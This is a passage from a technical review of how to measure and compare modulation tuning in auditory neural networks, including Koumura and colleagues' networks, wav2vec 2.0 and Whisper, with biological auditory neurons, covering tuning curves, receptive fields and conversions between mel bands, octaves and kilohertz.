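Physiologists normally analyse a neuron's response at a given modulation rate only if it is statistically significant. A network gives the same output every time it receives the same sound, so Koumura and colleagues set arbitrary thresholds instead of testing for significance. They ignored any synchrony below 0.01, and any average activity less than 0.01 above the unit's response to unmodulated noise. The second rule excludes units that become less active when the noise is modulated, although these units also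 carry information about modulation.

### Four types of curve

The next step is to sort each curve into one of four types. A curve's type determines whether the unit has a best modulation rate and an upper cutoff rate.

| Type | Rule | Best rate | Upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | Never below 80% of the maximum at rates slower than the peak | No | Yes |
| High-pass | Never below 80% of the maximum at rates faster than the peak | No | No |
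| Flat | Never below 80% of the maximum, or a total range under 0.1 | No | No |
| Band-pass | Any other curve | Yes | Yes |

The invented neuron from the section on neural recordings shows how much these rules matter. Its vector strength was 0.60 at 4 Hz and peaked at 0.70 at 8 Hz. This vector strength curve never falls below the 80% line, 0.56, on the slow side, so it counts as low-pass and has no best rate. If the experimenter had also tested 2 Hz and measured 0.50, the curve would be band-pass with a best rate of 8 Hz. The neuron's rate tuning curve is band-pass in either case, with a best rate of 32 Hz.

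A histogram of best rates leaves out every low-pass unit. If all the units in a layer follow modulations up to 10 Hz equally well, the layer contributes nothing to the histogram, although its tuning is clear. These units do have upper cutoffs, so it helps to report the cutoffs along with the best rates.

The network's 0.19-second window also limits the best rates its filters can have. The simple filter from the first section, which subtracts an earlier stretch of the envelope from a later one, would peak at about 4 Hz if shortened to fit this window. A filter of this kind therefore can't be tuned to 1 or 2 Hz, as some neurons in auditory cortex are. Anyone planning a comparison should check that the model's window is long enough for the slowest rates in the reference data.

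Tuning curves can also contain artefacts. Many units in the same layer had a peak or a notch at the same modulation rates. Koumura and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect the cause is the network's convolutions, in which each unit combines inputs spaced at regular intervals. In layer 12, the inputs are 594 samples, or 13.5 milliseconds, apart. A sum of values spaced this way responds equally to fluctuations at 5 Hz and 79 Hz, because the faster one completes one extra cycle between inputs. Peaks that many units share at the same rate probably reflect the network's layout more than what it learned.

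### Matching layers to brain regions

The team took the distributions of best rates and upper cutoffs from the figures of earlier animal studies. These covered seven stages: the auditory nerve, the cochlear nucleus, the superior olivary complex, the nuclei of the lateral lemniscus, the inferior colliculus, the thalamus and the auditory cortex. The studies defined the upper cutoff differently, for instance at 50%, 70% or 80% of the maximum, so the team recalculated the network's cutoffs using each study's definition.

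They measured the similarity between a layer and a region as one minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\max_f\left|F_{\text{layer}}(f)-F_{\text{region}}(f)\right|$$

Here $F(f)$ is the share of units, or neurons, whose best rate is $f$ or slower. The next table uses invented numbers.

| Best rate at or below (Hz) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
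|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units in the layer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of neurons in the region | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.3, so the similarity is 0.7. The team calculated this similarity for four properties (best rate and upper cutoff, each for synchrony and for average activity) and averaged the four results. The averages form a table with one row per layer and one column per brain region.

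In the network for environmental sounds, every curve in layers 1 and 2 was flat. Some units in layers 3 and 4 had synchrony tuning, but none had rate tuning. From layer 5 upwards, the typical best rate for synchrony fell and the number of units with rate tuning grew. Joris and colleagues describe the same two trends from brainstem to cortex. In the similarity table, lower layers were most like the early stages of hearing, middle layers like the middle stages, and upper layers like the thalamus and cortex. The speech network showed the same pattern, and neither network showed it before training.

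The networks were not trained to match neural data and had no built-in frequency analysis like the inner ear's. They also did not reduce the number of samples per second from layer to layer, so nothing forced the upper layers to follow only slow fluctuations. Koumura and colleagues suggest that this slowness helps with the task. A recognition network has to give the same answer throughout a sound, and units that followed fast fluctuations would make its answer change.

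The team measured the sharpness of tuning with a Q factor, the ratio of a curve's centre to its width, so broad curves have low values. Most units scored below 1. Units in layers 7 to 9 had a similar range to neurons in the inferior colliculus, where an earlier study had found values mostly between 0.5 and 1.5. These layers also resembled the inferior colliculus in best rates and cutoffs.

The evidence is weaker for the lower layers because of how the team handled missing data. No animal study had reported best rates for synchrony in the auditory nerve, or rate tuning in the nerve or the cochlear nucleus. In these cases the team gave a layer a similarity of 1 if none of its units had the property, and 0 otherwise. This rule covers three of the four properties for the auditory nerve. A layer without any tuning therefore scores 0.75 with the auditory nerve, 0.5 with the cochlear nucleus, 0.25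 with the superior olivary complex and 0 with all later regions. Layers 1 and 2 look "peripheral" because they have no tuning, even though real auditory nerve fibres do follow modulation.

The reference data come from cats, gerbils, rabbits, bats and monkeys, some of them awake. Many of the studies used modulated tones, while the network was tested only with noise. Tones and broadband sounds can give opposite results in the inferior colliculus, so the different test sounds may explain part of any mismatch with the reference data. The trend across layers is more trustworthy than the exact similarity of any one layer to one brain region.

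Koumura and colleagues condense the table into a single number, the cascade similarity, which is a weighted average of its entries. The weights are largest along the diagonal, where early layers are compared with early regions and late layers with late ones. They are smallest in the two corners where the first layer is compared with the cortex and the last layer with the auditory nerve. Reversing the order of a network's layers would lower its cascade similarity but not change its plain average similarity. The weights are scaled so that their squares average 1, so the score is useful for ranking networks but, unlike a percentage, has no natural maximum.

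### Giving a network a listening test

Researchers can also test a network as they would a human listener. In 2023, Koumura and colleagues repeated six human detection experiments on networks trained on everyday sounds or speech. They trained 80 networks with different numbers of layers and filter sizes, found that those with 13 layers did best, and kept the four most accurate of these. These four sorted everyday sounds into 50 categories with 48% accuracy. The speech networks identified 75% of phonemes.

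The six experiments all used noise as the carrier, and three of them came from Dau's work with narrow bands.

| Carrier bandwidth | Duration | Start of the modulation cycle | Is the modulated burst more powerful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 2 s | Random | No |
| 3 Hz | 1 s | Fixed | No |
| 31 Hz | 1 s | Fixed | No |
| 314 Hz | 1 s | Fixed | No |
| Broadband | 0.5 s | Fixed | Yes |
| Broadband | 2 s | Random | No |

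The last column shows where the modulated burst could be identified by its extra power. The team kept or removed this cue to match the human experiment.

In each trial, the network received two or three bursts of noise, one of them modulated, and the team averaged each unit's activity over the full length of each burst. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that sums these averages using adjustable weights, then estimated the probability that each burst was modulated. The burst with the highest probability was the network's answer. The classifier used units from one layer at a time, so each layer had its own results.

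The team ran 128 trials at each modulation depth, in steps of 4 dB. They trained the classifier on three quarters of the trials and tested it on the rest, rotating until every trial had been tested. They then fitted a smooth curve to the percentages correct and used it to find the depth at which the network was right 70.7% of the time, which is how the human studies defined threshold. With 128 trials, a score near 70.7% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so fitting the curve also smooths out a fair amount of chance variation.

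Sometimes a layer did too badly, or too well, at every depth for the team to find a threshold, so they used the end of the tested range instead. Leaving these cases out would have removed failures from the comparison and made the networks look more human than they were.

Each experiment had eight modulation rates, which makes 48 thresholds for the networks and 48 for people. The team compared the two sets by their correlation, which reflects the shape of the curves, and by their root-mean-square difference in decibels, which also reflects their height. If a model's thresholds were all 10 dB worse than people's, the correlation would still be 1, but the root-mean-square difference would be 10 dB.

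For everyday sounds, the layers around layer 10 of 13 were closest to human listeners on both measures. For speech, layers 8 and 9 were closest. The lower layers did worse, and the difference between layers was greatest for broadband noise. With the 314 Hz carrier, the threshold curves had nearly the same shape in every layer, so this experiment alone would hardly distinguish the layers.

The team then repeated the recordings from the 2019 study on these new networks. The layers that best matched human thresholds had tuning most like that of the inferior colliculus, thalamus and cortex, and for speech the closest match was the inferior colliculus. Koumura and colleagues infer that listeners may detect modulation from average firing rates in the midbrain and above. The results can show only that those averages contain enough information to produce human-like thresholds. The brain could instead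 detect modulation with neurons elsewhere, or from the timing of spikes.

### The read-out is part of the claim

A network trained to recognise the sounds of dogs and rain has no output for judgements about modulated noise, so a classifier makes them from the responses of the network's units. The choice of classifier can determine the result. To test this, Koumura and colleagues replaced the classifier with the method used in Dau's model, which compares each response with a template.

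The template was each unit's average response to 128 fully modulated noises at each moment, minus its average response to 128 unmodulated ones. The burst chosen in each trial was the one whose response, multiplied by the template and summed, gave the largest total. With the same networks, sounds and definition of threshold, the match with human listeners largely disappeared. The last layers came closest, but they still matched listeners less well than when averaged activity was used.

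The team could not explain the failure. Part of it may come from the two experiments in which the modulation started at a random point in its cycle. Averaging responses that rise and fall at different times cancels most of the fluctuation, so the template would contain little of the pattern it was supposed to detect. This can't explain the failure in the other four experiments, where the starting point was fixed. The products also give the most weight to units with large outputs, whether or not those units detect modulation well.

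A claim such as "layer 10 has human-like sensitivity" is therefore incomplete, because the human-like thresholds come from layer 10 together with a logistic regression on its time-averaged activity. The regression adds quite a lot of power, since it learned new weights for every depth, rate and carrier and could combine as many as 512 units from a layer. A listener usually gets limited practice.

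An auditory model with a modulation filter bank, built to imitate human hearing, matched people more closely than any of the networks. Koumura and colleagues calculated the same two scores from the model's published results and got a correlation of 0.95 and an error of 2.3 dB. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the earlier study of the auditory model did not test the 2 Hz carrier or the two-second broadband noise. The model's designers also used human data to build it, while the networks' training for sound recognition used none. The 2.3 dB error is still a useful benchmark because it shows how close a model can come to averaged human data.

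The networks also differ from people in having no internal noise. People's hearing varies from moment to moment, and auditory models usually add random noise to imitate this. In these networks, the only randomness comes from the noise carriers and the random starting points. With a pure-tone carrier and a fixed starting point, every unmodulated burst would produce exactly the same response, so a classifier could in principle detect almost any modulation, however shallow. Thresholds for tones would be meaningless unless the experimenter added noise to the units. Koumura and colleagues think realistic internal noise might also bring the existing results closer to people's.

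The same approach extends to other listening experiments. The Japanese research database KAKEN lists a 2024 conference talk by this team on simulating modulation masking, in which one modulation makes another harder to detect. Dau used masking to test for separate modulation channels, so simulating it could test more directly whether a network has them.

### Receptive fields from a network's responses

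Modulated noise varies only in time, so the tuning curves above don't measure tuning to spectral modulation. A spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF) does, and the reverse correlation physiologists use to estimate STRFs also works on a network. A network doesn't fatigue and its responses contain no random noise, so the experimenter can use hours of sound. With enough sound, nearly all the error in predicting a unit's response comes from nonlinearity, whereas noise also contributes to the error for a neuron. If an STRF explains 60% of the variation in a unit's output, the other 40% is a fair measure of how much the linear description misses.

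Khatami and Escabí (2020), in *Spiking network optimized for word recognition in noise predicts auditory system hierarchy*, estimated STRFs for the simulated neurons of a six-layer spiking network that receives its input from a model of the inner ear. They searched for the settings that best identified ten digits, spoken by eight talkers, in a babble of other voices. In the best network, each layer integrated its input over 1.9 times as long as the layer below, from about 0.5 milliseconds in the first layer to 12.5 in the last. The STRFs became longer and later from layer to layer, while the range of audio frequencies they covered barely changed. STRFs measured in cats changed in the same way from the auditory nerve to the inferior colliculus, thalamus and cortex.

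This agrees with the slowing in the networks of Koumura and colleagues, but more of the similarity was built in. Khatami and Escabí set the first layer to imitate the auditory nerve, and the search adjusted only three numbers, which controlled how integration time, the spread of connections and the firing threshold changed from layer to layer. But the factor of 1.9 came from the search. In a comparison network with the same integration time in every layer, the STRFs stayed equally short throughout.

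An STRF can also miss a unit's tuning completely. Consider a unit that takes the energy in one band now, $x_1$, and the energy 100 milliseconds ago, $x_2$, and passes them through two hidden units:

$$y=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

The unit's output is large when the energy rises or falls. Weights of 1 and −1 fit its response to rises, and weights of −1 and 1 fit its response to falls. If rises and falls are equally common, the best single fit has weights of 0 and 0, so the STRF is blank. The synchrony tuning curve is also 0 at every rate, because the unit responds twice per cycle, half a cycle apart, and the two responses cancel. Only the rate tuning curve shows the tuning. It is proportional to $|\sin(0.1\pi f)|$, which first peaks at 5 Hz.

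### One receptive field for each moment

Instead of one STRF for all sounds, Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, calculate one for each moment of the sound. Their method applies most simply to networks of rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero if it is negative. For any particular sound, some units are off and the rest simply pass on their sum. Removing the units that are off leaves a purely linear network, and multiplying its remaining weights together gives a single set of weights on the spectrogram:

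$$\text{DSTRF}(x)=\hat W_L\,\hat W_{L-1}\cdots\hat W_1$$

Here $x$ is the stretch of spectrogram the network is processing, and $\hat W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ with zeros in the rows of the units that are off. If the hidden units have no added constants, multiplying the dynamic spectrotemporal receptive field (DSTRF) by $x$ gives exactly the network's output, apart from any constant in the last layer. The DSTRF is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so standard machine learning software can calculate it automatically.

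In the example above, the input $(3, 1)$ switches on only the first hidden unit, so the DSTRF is $(1, -1)$ and the output is 2. The input $(1, 3)$ gives a DSTRF of $(-1, 1)$ and the same output. Both DSTRFs have the same modulation tuning, with a first peak at 5 Hz, because reversing the signs doesn't change the magnitude of a Fourier transform. To get a unit's modulation tuning from its DSTRFs, one should therefore take the magnitude of each DSTRF's Fourier transform and then average the magnitudes. Averaging the DSTRFs first would cancel them out and give the same blank field as before.

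Keshishian and colleagues applied the method to brain recordings from five patients with epilepsy who listened to 30 minutes of stories. They trained a separate network for each electrode to predict its activity from the previous 400 milliseconds of the spectrogram. The networks predicted better than ordinary STRFs at 87 of 97 sites. The gain was larger in the superior temporal gyrus than in Heschl's gyrus, so responses in the superior temporal gyrus are further from linear.

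The DSTRFs changed over time in three ways. Sometimes the pattern kept its shape but became stronger or weaker, which may reflect adaptation to recent sound. Sometimes the shape changed. In the third kind of change, which Keshishian and colleagues call temporal hold, the pattern stayed the same but moved to longer and longer delays, as if the site were still responding to a sound it had just received. Temporal hold was longer in the superior temporal gyrus.

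Temporal hold, which lets a site respond for a long time to a brief, fast feature, can distort an ordinary modulation analysis. A single STRF combines the pattern at all its delays, which smears it in time and makes the site look tuned to slower modulations than the feature contains. The same could happen with a unit in a speech model, so a low best rate from an STRF doesn't always mean that the unit ignores fast changes. Aligning the DSTRFs by delay before averaging them, as Keshishian and colleagues did when looking for distinct shapes, reduces the smearing. After alignment, 85% of their sites had only one main shape.

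These networks learned to predict brain activity, but the calculation needs only a network and an input, so it also applies to networks that learned to recognise speech. According to Keshishian and colleagues, it does not work for networks with recurrent connections, which would exclude the recurrent layers in Riad and colleagues' speech detector, though the Gabor filters come before those layers. In networks with smoother activation functions or attention, the gradient still exists but describes only how the output responds to small changes in the sound.

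### Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured modulation tuning in the units of wav2vec 2.0, Whisper or HuBERT, another Meta model that learns from speech without transcripts. Other studies have used test sounds to measure different properties of large models. *Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models* simulates brain-scanning experiments on several kinds of speech model. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) found a map of preferred audio frequencies in a model's audio encoder. It also found units that responded less to scrambled recordings, which kept the basic acoustic features of the originals but not the speech, than to intact ones.

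The closest work on modulation is *End-to-end topographic auditory models replicate signatures of human auditory cortex* by Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025). They trained two types of network to recognise words, speakers and background sounds. In some versions, they arranged the units on a two-dimensional sheet and added a training goal that favoured similar weights in neighbouring units. Preferred modulation rates changed smoothly across the sheet in these versions, as they do across parts of auditory cortex, but were disordered in the ordinary versions. Versions with and without the extra goal predicted brain scans of people listening to natural sounds about equally well.

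The smooth maps are not very surprising, because units with similar weights usually have similar tuning, and the training directly rewarded similar weights. The paper compares the layout of tuning on the sheet with that in cortex by eye. It doesn't specify the test sounds or compare the range of preferred rates with that of neurons, so it doesn't show whether these networks are tuned to the same modulations as the brain.

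Applying the 2019 procedure to the large speech models would take some changes. One is that synchrony curves should stop at 25 Hz, because Whisper's units cannot follow an envelope faster than about that rate. The vector strength formula still returns values at higher rates, but they can be misleading. At Whisper's 50 frames per second, a 45 Hz fluctuation gives exactly the same series of phases as a 5 Hz one running backwards, so a unit that fluctuates at 5 Hz for some other reason could appear to follow 45 Hz modulation.

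The seven convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0 reduce 16,000 samples per second to 3,200 after the first layer and then halve the number six times, down to 50. The fastest modulation that units can follow therefore drops from 1,600 Hz in the first layer to 25 Hz in the seventh, regardless of training. This design alone would produce much of any fall in upper cutoffs from layer to layer, even if the fall resembled the one between the ear and the cortex. A more useful measure is how far each layer's cutoffs lie below its own limit.

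The outputs of the later layers can be negative and have no lower bound, so adding a fixed constant won't make vector strength valid for them. One solution is to divide the size of the output's fluctuation at the modulation rate by the output's standard deviation. Adding a constant to the output doesn't change this ratio, which is largest when the output only follows the modulation. The ratio can't be compared with published vector strengths, but best rates and relative cutoffs can still be compared with published values, as long as the comparison allows for the different measure.

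## Putting model and biological tuning on the same axes

Training can't tune a filter to a modulation that the model's design leaves out. The step between frames may be too long for fast modulation, the filter too short for slow modulation, or the spectrogram too coarse for fine spectral detail. It is best to calculate which modulations a model can represent before comparing it with biology, because a mismatch outside that range isn't evidence about what the model learned. The model and biological measurements also need the same units, the same treatment of loudness and the same sign convention for rising and falling sounds.

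### The range in time

The step between successive outputs sets the fastest modulation a unit can follow. Each cycle needs at least two output values, so a 10 millisecond step allows rates up to 50 Hz and a 20 millisecond step up to 25 Hz. The duration of sound that reaches the unit limits the slowest modulation, because $T$ seconds of sound hold a full cycle only at rates of $1/T$ or above.

The slow limit is less strict, because a low-pass filter responds to arbitrarily slow modulation. A linear filter of length $T$ that ignores steady sound can have a best rate below $1/T$, but never below $1/(2T)$, the rate at which half a cycle fits in the filter. Its best rate equals $1/(2T)$ only if the filter just takes the difference between the input at its two ends.

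Koumura and colleagues gave their networks 0.19 seconds of everyday sound or 0.26 seconds of speech. These clips are too short to hold a full cycle of modulation below about 5 Hz and 4 Hz respectively, although listeners depend most on modulations of 1 to 7 Hz. The lower layers cover much less sound. In the 13-layer network, the published filter sizes and spacings imply that the first layer covers 8 milliseconds, the fifth 33 and the last 185. The slowest modulation that can complete a cycle within a layer's window therefore falls from 126 Hz to 30 Hz to 5.4 Hz, whatever the network learns. This could explain part of the shift towards slower modulations from layer to layer, although the untrained network, with the same layout, showed no clear tuning.

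The same calculation works for the large speech models. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives the kernel widths and steps of the model's seven convolutional layers, and *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives those of Whisper. Each layer increases the length of audio covered by an amount equal to its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the step of the layer below. The sixth layer of wav2vec 2.0 covers 15 milliseconds in steps of 10. The seventh has a kernel width of 2, so it covers 15 + 10, or 25, milliseconds.

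| Part of the model | Step | Fastest rate | Sound covered | Slowest full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, convolutional layer 1 | 0.3 ms | 1,600 Hz | 0.6 ms | 1,600 Hz |
| wav2vec 2.0, convolutional layer 6 | 10 ms | 50 Hz | 15 ms | 67 Hz |
| wav2vec 2.0, convolutional layer 7 | 20 ms | 25 Hz | 25 ms | 40 Hz |
| wav2vec 2.0, positional layer | 20 ms | 25 Hz | 2.6 s | 0.4 Hz |
| Whisper, convolutional layer 1 | 10 ms | 50 Hz | 45 ms | 22 Hz |
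| Whisper, convolutional layer 2 | 20 ms | 25 Hz | 65 ms | 15 Hz |
| Whisper, attention layers | 20 ms | 25 Hz | 30 s | 0.03 Hz |

None of the seven convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0 covers enough sound to contain a full cycle of any modulation slower than the layer's own upper limit. Whisper's two convolutional layers do only slightly better. These layers cannot contain filters tuned to 4 Hz, because their units can only follow slow modulation as a low-pass filter does. In wav2vec 2.0, tuning to syllable rates can first appear in the positional layer, a convolution over 128 successive outputs that provides later layers with information about the order of those outputs. The Transformer layers that follow combine information from the whole recording.

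The range also depends on which version of a model a study used, even when both studies use "wav2vec 2.0 features". *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* removed the seventh layer to get a 10 millisecond step, which raises the upper limit to 50 Hz. *Bridging Self-Supervised Learning and Speech Enhancement* (2026) takes the output of the last Transformer layer, where the limit is 25 Hz but each output covers the whole utterance.

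Modulations near the upper limit are weaker when they reach the network. Whisper computes its spectrogram with a 25 millisecond Hann window, which fades to zero at both ends. For a noise whose power fluctuates, averaging over this window leaves about 99% of the fluctuation at 7 Hz, 86% at 25 Hz and 53% at 50 Hz. About 27% of a 70 Hz fluctuation remains, and at 100 frames per second it looks exactly like one at 30 Hz. A response to 70 Hz modulation may therefore come from a filter tuned to 30 Hz.

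### From mel bands to octaves

Most spectrogram models divide frequency into mel bands, which imitate the way listeners judge distances in pitch. They are close together at low frequencies and further apart at high ones. A filter's spectral modulation therefore comes out in cycles per band, while most physiologists use cycles per octave. The standard formula, from the HTK speech recognition toolkit, converts a frequency $f$ in Hz to mels:

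$$m = 2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

Riad and colleagues used 64 bands from 0 to 8,000 Hz. That range is 2,840 mels wide, so the band centres are 2,840/65, or 43.7, mels apart. Differentiating the formula gives the number of bands per octave around any frequency:

$$B(f) \approx 17.9\,\frac{f}{f+700}$$

Multiplying cycles per band by $B(f)$ gives cycles per octave. Riad and colleagues did not publish this conversion. The next table shows the conversion for their nine-band kernel, calculated from their settings.

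| Centre frequency | 250 Hz | 1,000 Hz | 4,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands per octave | 4.7 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Octaves covered by nine bands | 1.9 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Coarsest full cycle, in cycles per octave | 0.52 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Finest pattern, in cycles per octave | 2.4 | 5.3 | 7.6 |

The values for 250 Hz are rougher than the others because the spacing changes quickly there. Nine bands around 250 Hz span 98 to 431 Hz from edge to edge, or 2.1 octaves.

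The monkey neurons that Riad and colleagues used for comparison had a median preference of 0.4 cycles per octave. One cycle at that density spans 2.5 octaves, or about 26 bands near 1,000 Hz, and the nine-band kernel covers only a third of it. The half-cycle rule from the time axis applies here too. The kernel's outermost bands are eight apart, so a filter that ignores energy common to all bands can't peak below 1/16 of a cycle per band, which is 0.66 cycles per octave near 1,000 Hz and 0.95 near 4,000 Hz. Such a filter could prefer 0.4 only at low frequencies, where the limit is about 0.3.

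A plot of the filters' parameters would not show this, because training can set a parameter to 0.038 cycles per band, which corresponds to 0.4 cycles per octave near 1,000 Hz. The nine weights would then form a gentle hump or slope, without the alternating bands of excitation and inhibition expected from that value. The same applies to the "low" region that Riad and colleagues bounded at 0.08. If the unit is cycles per band, the boundary is about 0.84 cycles per octave near 1,000 Hz, 0.38 near 250 Hz and 1.2 near 4,000 Hz. One cycle at the boundary spans 12.5 bands, so no filter inside that region holds a full cycle.

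A convolution also slides the same weights along the frequency axis. A filter with one cycle in nine bands is therefore tuned to 0.52 cycles per octave at 250 Hz and 1.7 at 4,000 Hz. A neuron has only one value because its best frequency is fixed. A fair comparison requires calculating the filter's value at each neuron's best frequency, or at least at several frequencies.

### The formula behind the word "mel"

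These figures assume the HTK formula, but the study's published code, *learnable strf*, probably uses a different one. It computes its spectrograms with the nnAudio toolbox. *nnAudio* (2019) says that there is no single "right" mel formula, and the toolbox's documentation gives a non-HTK formula as the default, which is linear up to 1,000 Hz and logarithmic above. Unless the training script overrode this default, the 64 bands are spaced at about 14.5 per octave everywhere above 1,000 Hz, but only 3.7 per octave near 250 Hz.

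The kernel then covers about 0.62 octaves at 1,000 Hz and above, which is a quarter of a cycle at 0.4 cycles per octave. The lowest possible peak rises to about 0.9 cycles per octave. The conclusion is the same with either formula, and slightly stronger with the default.

The audio library librosa uses the linear-then-logarithmic mel formula by default, while PyTorch's audio package uses the HTK formula. Two scripts that both use 64 mel bands can therefore differ by more than a third in cycles per octave at 1,000 Hz. Whisper's mel filters come from librosa's default, according to a copy of its code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Whisper's 80 bands are spaced at about 18 per octave above 1,000 Hz, so they can represent at most 9 cycles per octave there. The HTK formula would have given 13 bands per octave at 1,000 Hz.

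The units of stored parameters need the same check. In the formula that Riad and colleagues published, the frequency of a filter's wave is in cycles, but in the code it is in radians, so the stored number has to be divided by $2\pi$. The code also places the nine bands at points from −4 to 5, which are 1.125 apart instead of 1. A filter with a stored frequency of 0.5 and an angle of 30° therefore has a spectral modulation of $0.5 \times \sin 30° \times 1.125/2\pi$, or 0.045 cycles per band, which is 0.47 cycles per octave near 1,000 Hz by the HTK formula. Its temporal modulation is 7 Hz. Someone who read 0.5 as cycles and assumed the points were 1 apart would get 2.6 cycles per octave and 43 Hz.

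Models that take the raw waveform have no frequency axis to convert. The first layer of wav2vec 2.0 has 512 channels, and nothing in its training puts them in order of frequency. *LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) found that filters initialized in frequency order tended to stay in order during training. If a model's filters did not start in order, the spectral modulation tuning of units in later layers has to be measured with test sounds such as ripples, whose spacing the experimenter sets directly in cycles per octave.

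### From octaves to kilohertz

The main intelligibility results are in cycles per kilohertz, which takes one more conversion. An octave that starts at $f$ kilohertz is $f$ kilohertz wide, so

$$\Omega_{\text{kHz}} = \frac{\Omega_{\text{oct}}}{f}$$

At 500 Hz, 2 cycles per octave are therefore 4 cycles per kilohertz, as in the first section's example. This convention counts cycles over the whole octave above $f$. Using the slope at $f$, as in the band calculation, gives a value 44% higher, or 5.8 cycles per kilohertz at 500 Hz. Either convention works if it is used for both the model and the biological tuning.

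A number converted from cycles per kilohertz to cycles per octave is almost meaningless without the frequency used to convert it, which can vary even within a single paper. Elliott and Theunissen equate 4 cycles per kilohertz with 2 cycles per octave, which fits an octave starting at 500 Hz. Elsewhere they equate 1 cycle per kilohertz with 1.7 cycles per octave, which fits an octave starting at 1,700 Hz. The 500 Hz conversion would turn that 1 cycle per kilohertz into 0.5 cycles per octave, less than a third of the stated value.

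Repeating the measurement on a logarithmic frequency axis avoids the conversion. Elliott and Theunissen did this by filtering their sentences again, and found that modulations below 2 cycles per octave matter for understanding speech. However, formants, male harmonics and female harmonics form three separate regions of spectral modulation on a linear axis, but merge into one region below 4 cycles per octave on a logarithmic axis. A model filter in that region might follow vowel identity or the pitch of the voice, and its value in cycles per octave isn't enough to tell which.

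### Effects of the input spectrogram

The analysis window of a spectrogram trades time resolution against frequency resolution. In Elliott and Theunissen's analysis, a window of 10 milliseconds and 16 Hz limited the modulations to 50 Hz and 31 cycles per kilohertz, while a window of 1.25 milliseconds and 128 Hz limited them to 402 Hz and 3.9 cycles per kilohertz. The choice of window can therefore move a feature from one axis to the other. A voice at 200 Hz has harmonics at 5 cycles per kilohertz, which the first window shows as spectral modulation. This exceeds the second window's spectral limit, so the voice appears there as temporal modulation at 200 Hz. An STRF from one kind of spectrogram and a model filter from the other could respond to the same voice but have completely different coordinates.

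A mel spectrogram can lose a voice's pitch on both the spectral and temporal axes. By the HTK formula, 64 bands are about 182 Hz apart near 4,000 Hz, so the finest spectral pattern they can represent there is 2.7 cycles per kilohertz. The harmonics of a 220 Hz voice form a pattern of 4.5 cycles per kilohertz, which the bands can represent only below about 2,100 Hz. For a 150 Hz voice, the limit is about 1,200 Hz. With a 10 millisecond step, the temporal axis can't represent a 220 Hz fluctuation either. The high-frequency harmonics are therefore missing from the input to the model's first filter.

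Compression changes the scale of modulation depth. Whisper takes the logarithm of the power in each band, and Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram* documents the remaining steps. The code sets a floor 80 dB below the loudest value, raises anything lower to that floor, then adds 4 and divides by 4, so a change of 40 dB is one unit at the network's input. Modulation at a depth of 0.1 swings by 1.7 dB, or 0.04 units, and at a depth of 0.5 by 9.5 dB, or 0.24 units, so the swing at the input grows slightly faster than in proportion to depth. For neural studies that modulate sounds sinusoidally in linear amplitude, the same logarithm must be applied before their STRFs are compared with Whisper's filters. The floor mostly affects quiet sounds, and one loud click raises it for the whole clip.

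The original wav2vec 2.0 design normalises each waveform to a standard deviation of 1. This preserves modulation depth because it scales every sample equally. But if the experimenter feeds each burst to the model separately, normalisation removes differences in overall power between bursts, which listeners could use as a cue in some detection experiments.

Normalising each band of the spectrogram has a larger effect. If a program subtracts a band's average and divides by its standard deviation clip by clip, a shallow modulation in an otherwise steady clip comes out almost as large as a deep one, so thresholds from the model would be misleading. Calculating the average and standard deviation once from ordinary speech and using them for every test sound avoids the problem.

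Some models learn this step. The front end that Zeghidour and colleagues designed uses per-channel energy normalisation, which divides the energy $E$ in a band by its running average $M$:

$$\text{PCEN} = \left(\frac{E}{(\varepsilon+M)^{\alpha}}+\delta\right)^{r}-\delta^{r}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, $\alpha$ sets how strongly the average counts, and $\delta$ and $r$ set the compression. When the energy changes slowly, the average keeps up and the division cancels most of the change. With $\alpha = 1$ and a time constant of 0.25 seconds for the average, the ratio $E/M$ keeps about 37% of a shallow fluctuation at 0.25 Hz, 84% at 1 Hz and 99% at 4 Hz. A low-pass filter after this step would therefore appear band-pass when tested with sounds, much like human sensitivity to temporal modulation. The fall-off at slow rates would come from the normalisation,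 so it wouldn't be visible in the filter's weights.

### Rising and falling sweeps

A ripple that drifts upwards and one that drifts downwards can have the same rate and spacing, so one of the two numbers needs a sign to tell them apart. Elliott and Theunissen keep spectral modulation positive and give falling sweeps a positive temporal modulation. The ripple formula in the section on listeners does the same, because $\omega t + \Omega x$ stays constant only if $x$ falls as $t$ rises. In Riad and colleagues' formula, a filter with two positive values is also a falling sweep, but they describe positive temporal modulation as rising in their text.

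A pattern whose temporal and spectral modulation are both negative is the same as one with both positive, apart from a possible change of overall sign. In the released code, a filter's angle can start anywhere in the full circle, so many filters may begin with negative spectral modulation. These filters need both signs flipped before rising and falling sweeps are counted, or the sweep direction can easily be reversed.

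The direction of the time axis also matters. Physiologists plot an STRF against delay, so the most recent sound is at delay zero and time runs backwards. Most machine learning software slides a kernel over the spectrogram without reversing the kernel, so time runs forwards. An array of weights that prefers a falling sweep when used as a kernel therefore prefers a rising sweep when read as an STRF. Playing the model one rising ripple and one falling ripple is a quick way to check the direction.

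### A list to fill in before comparing

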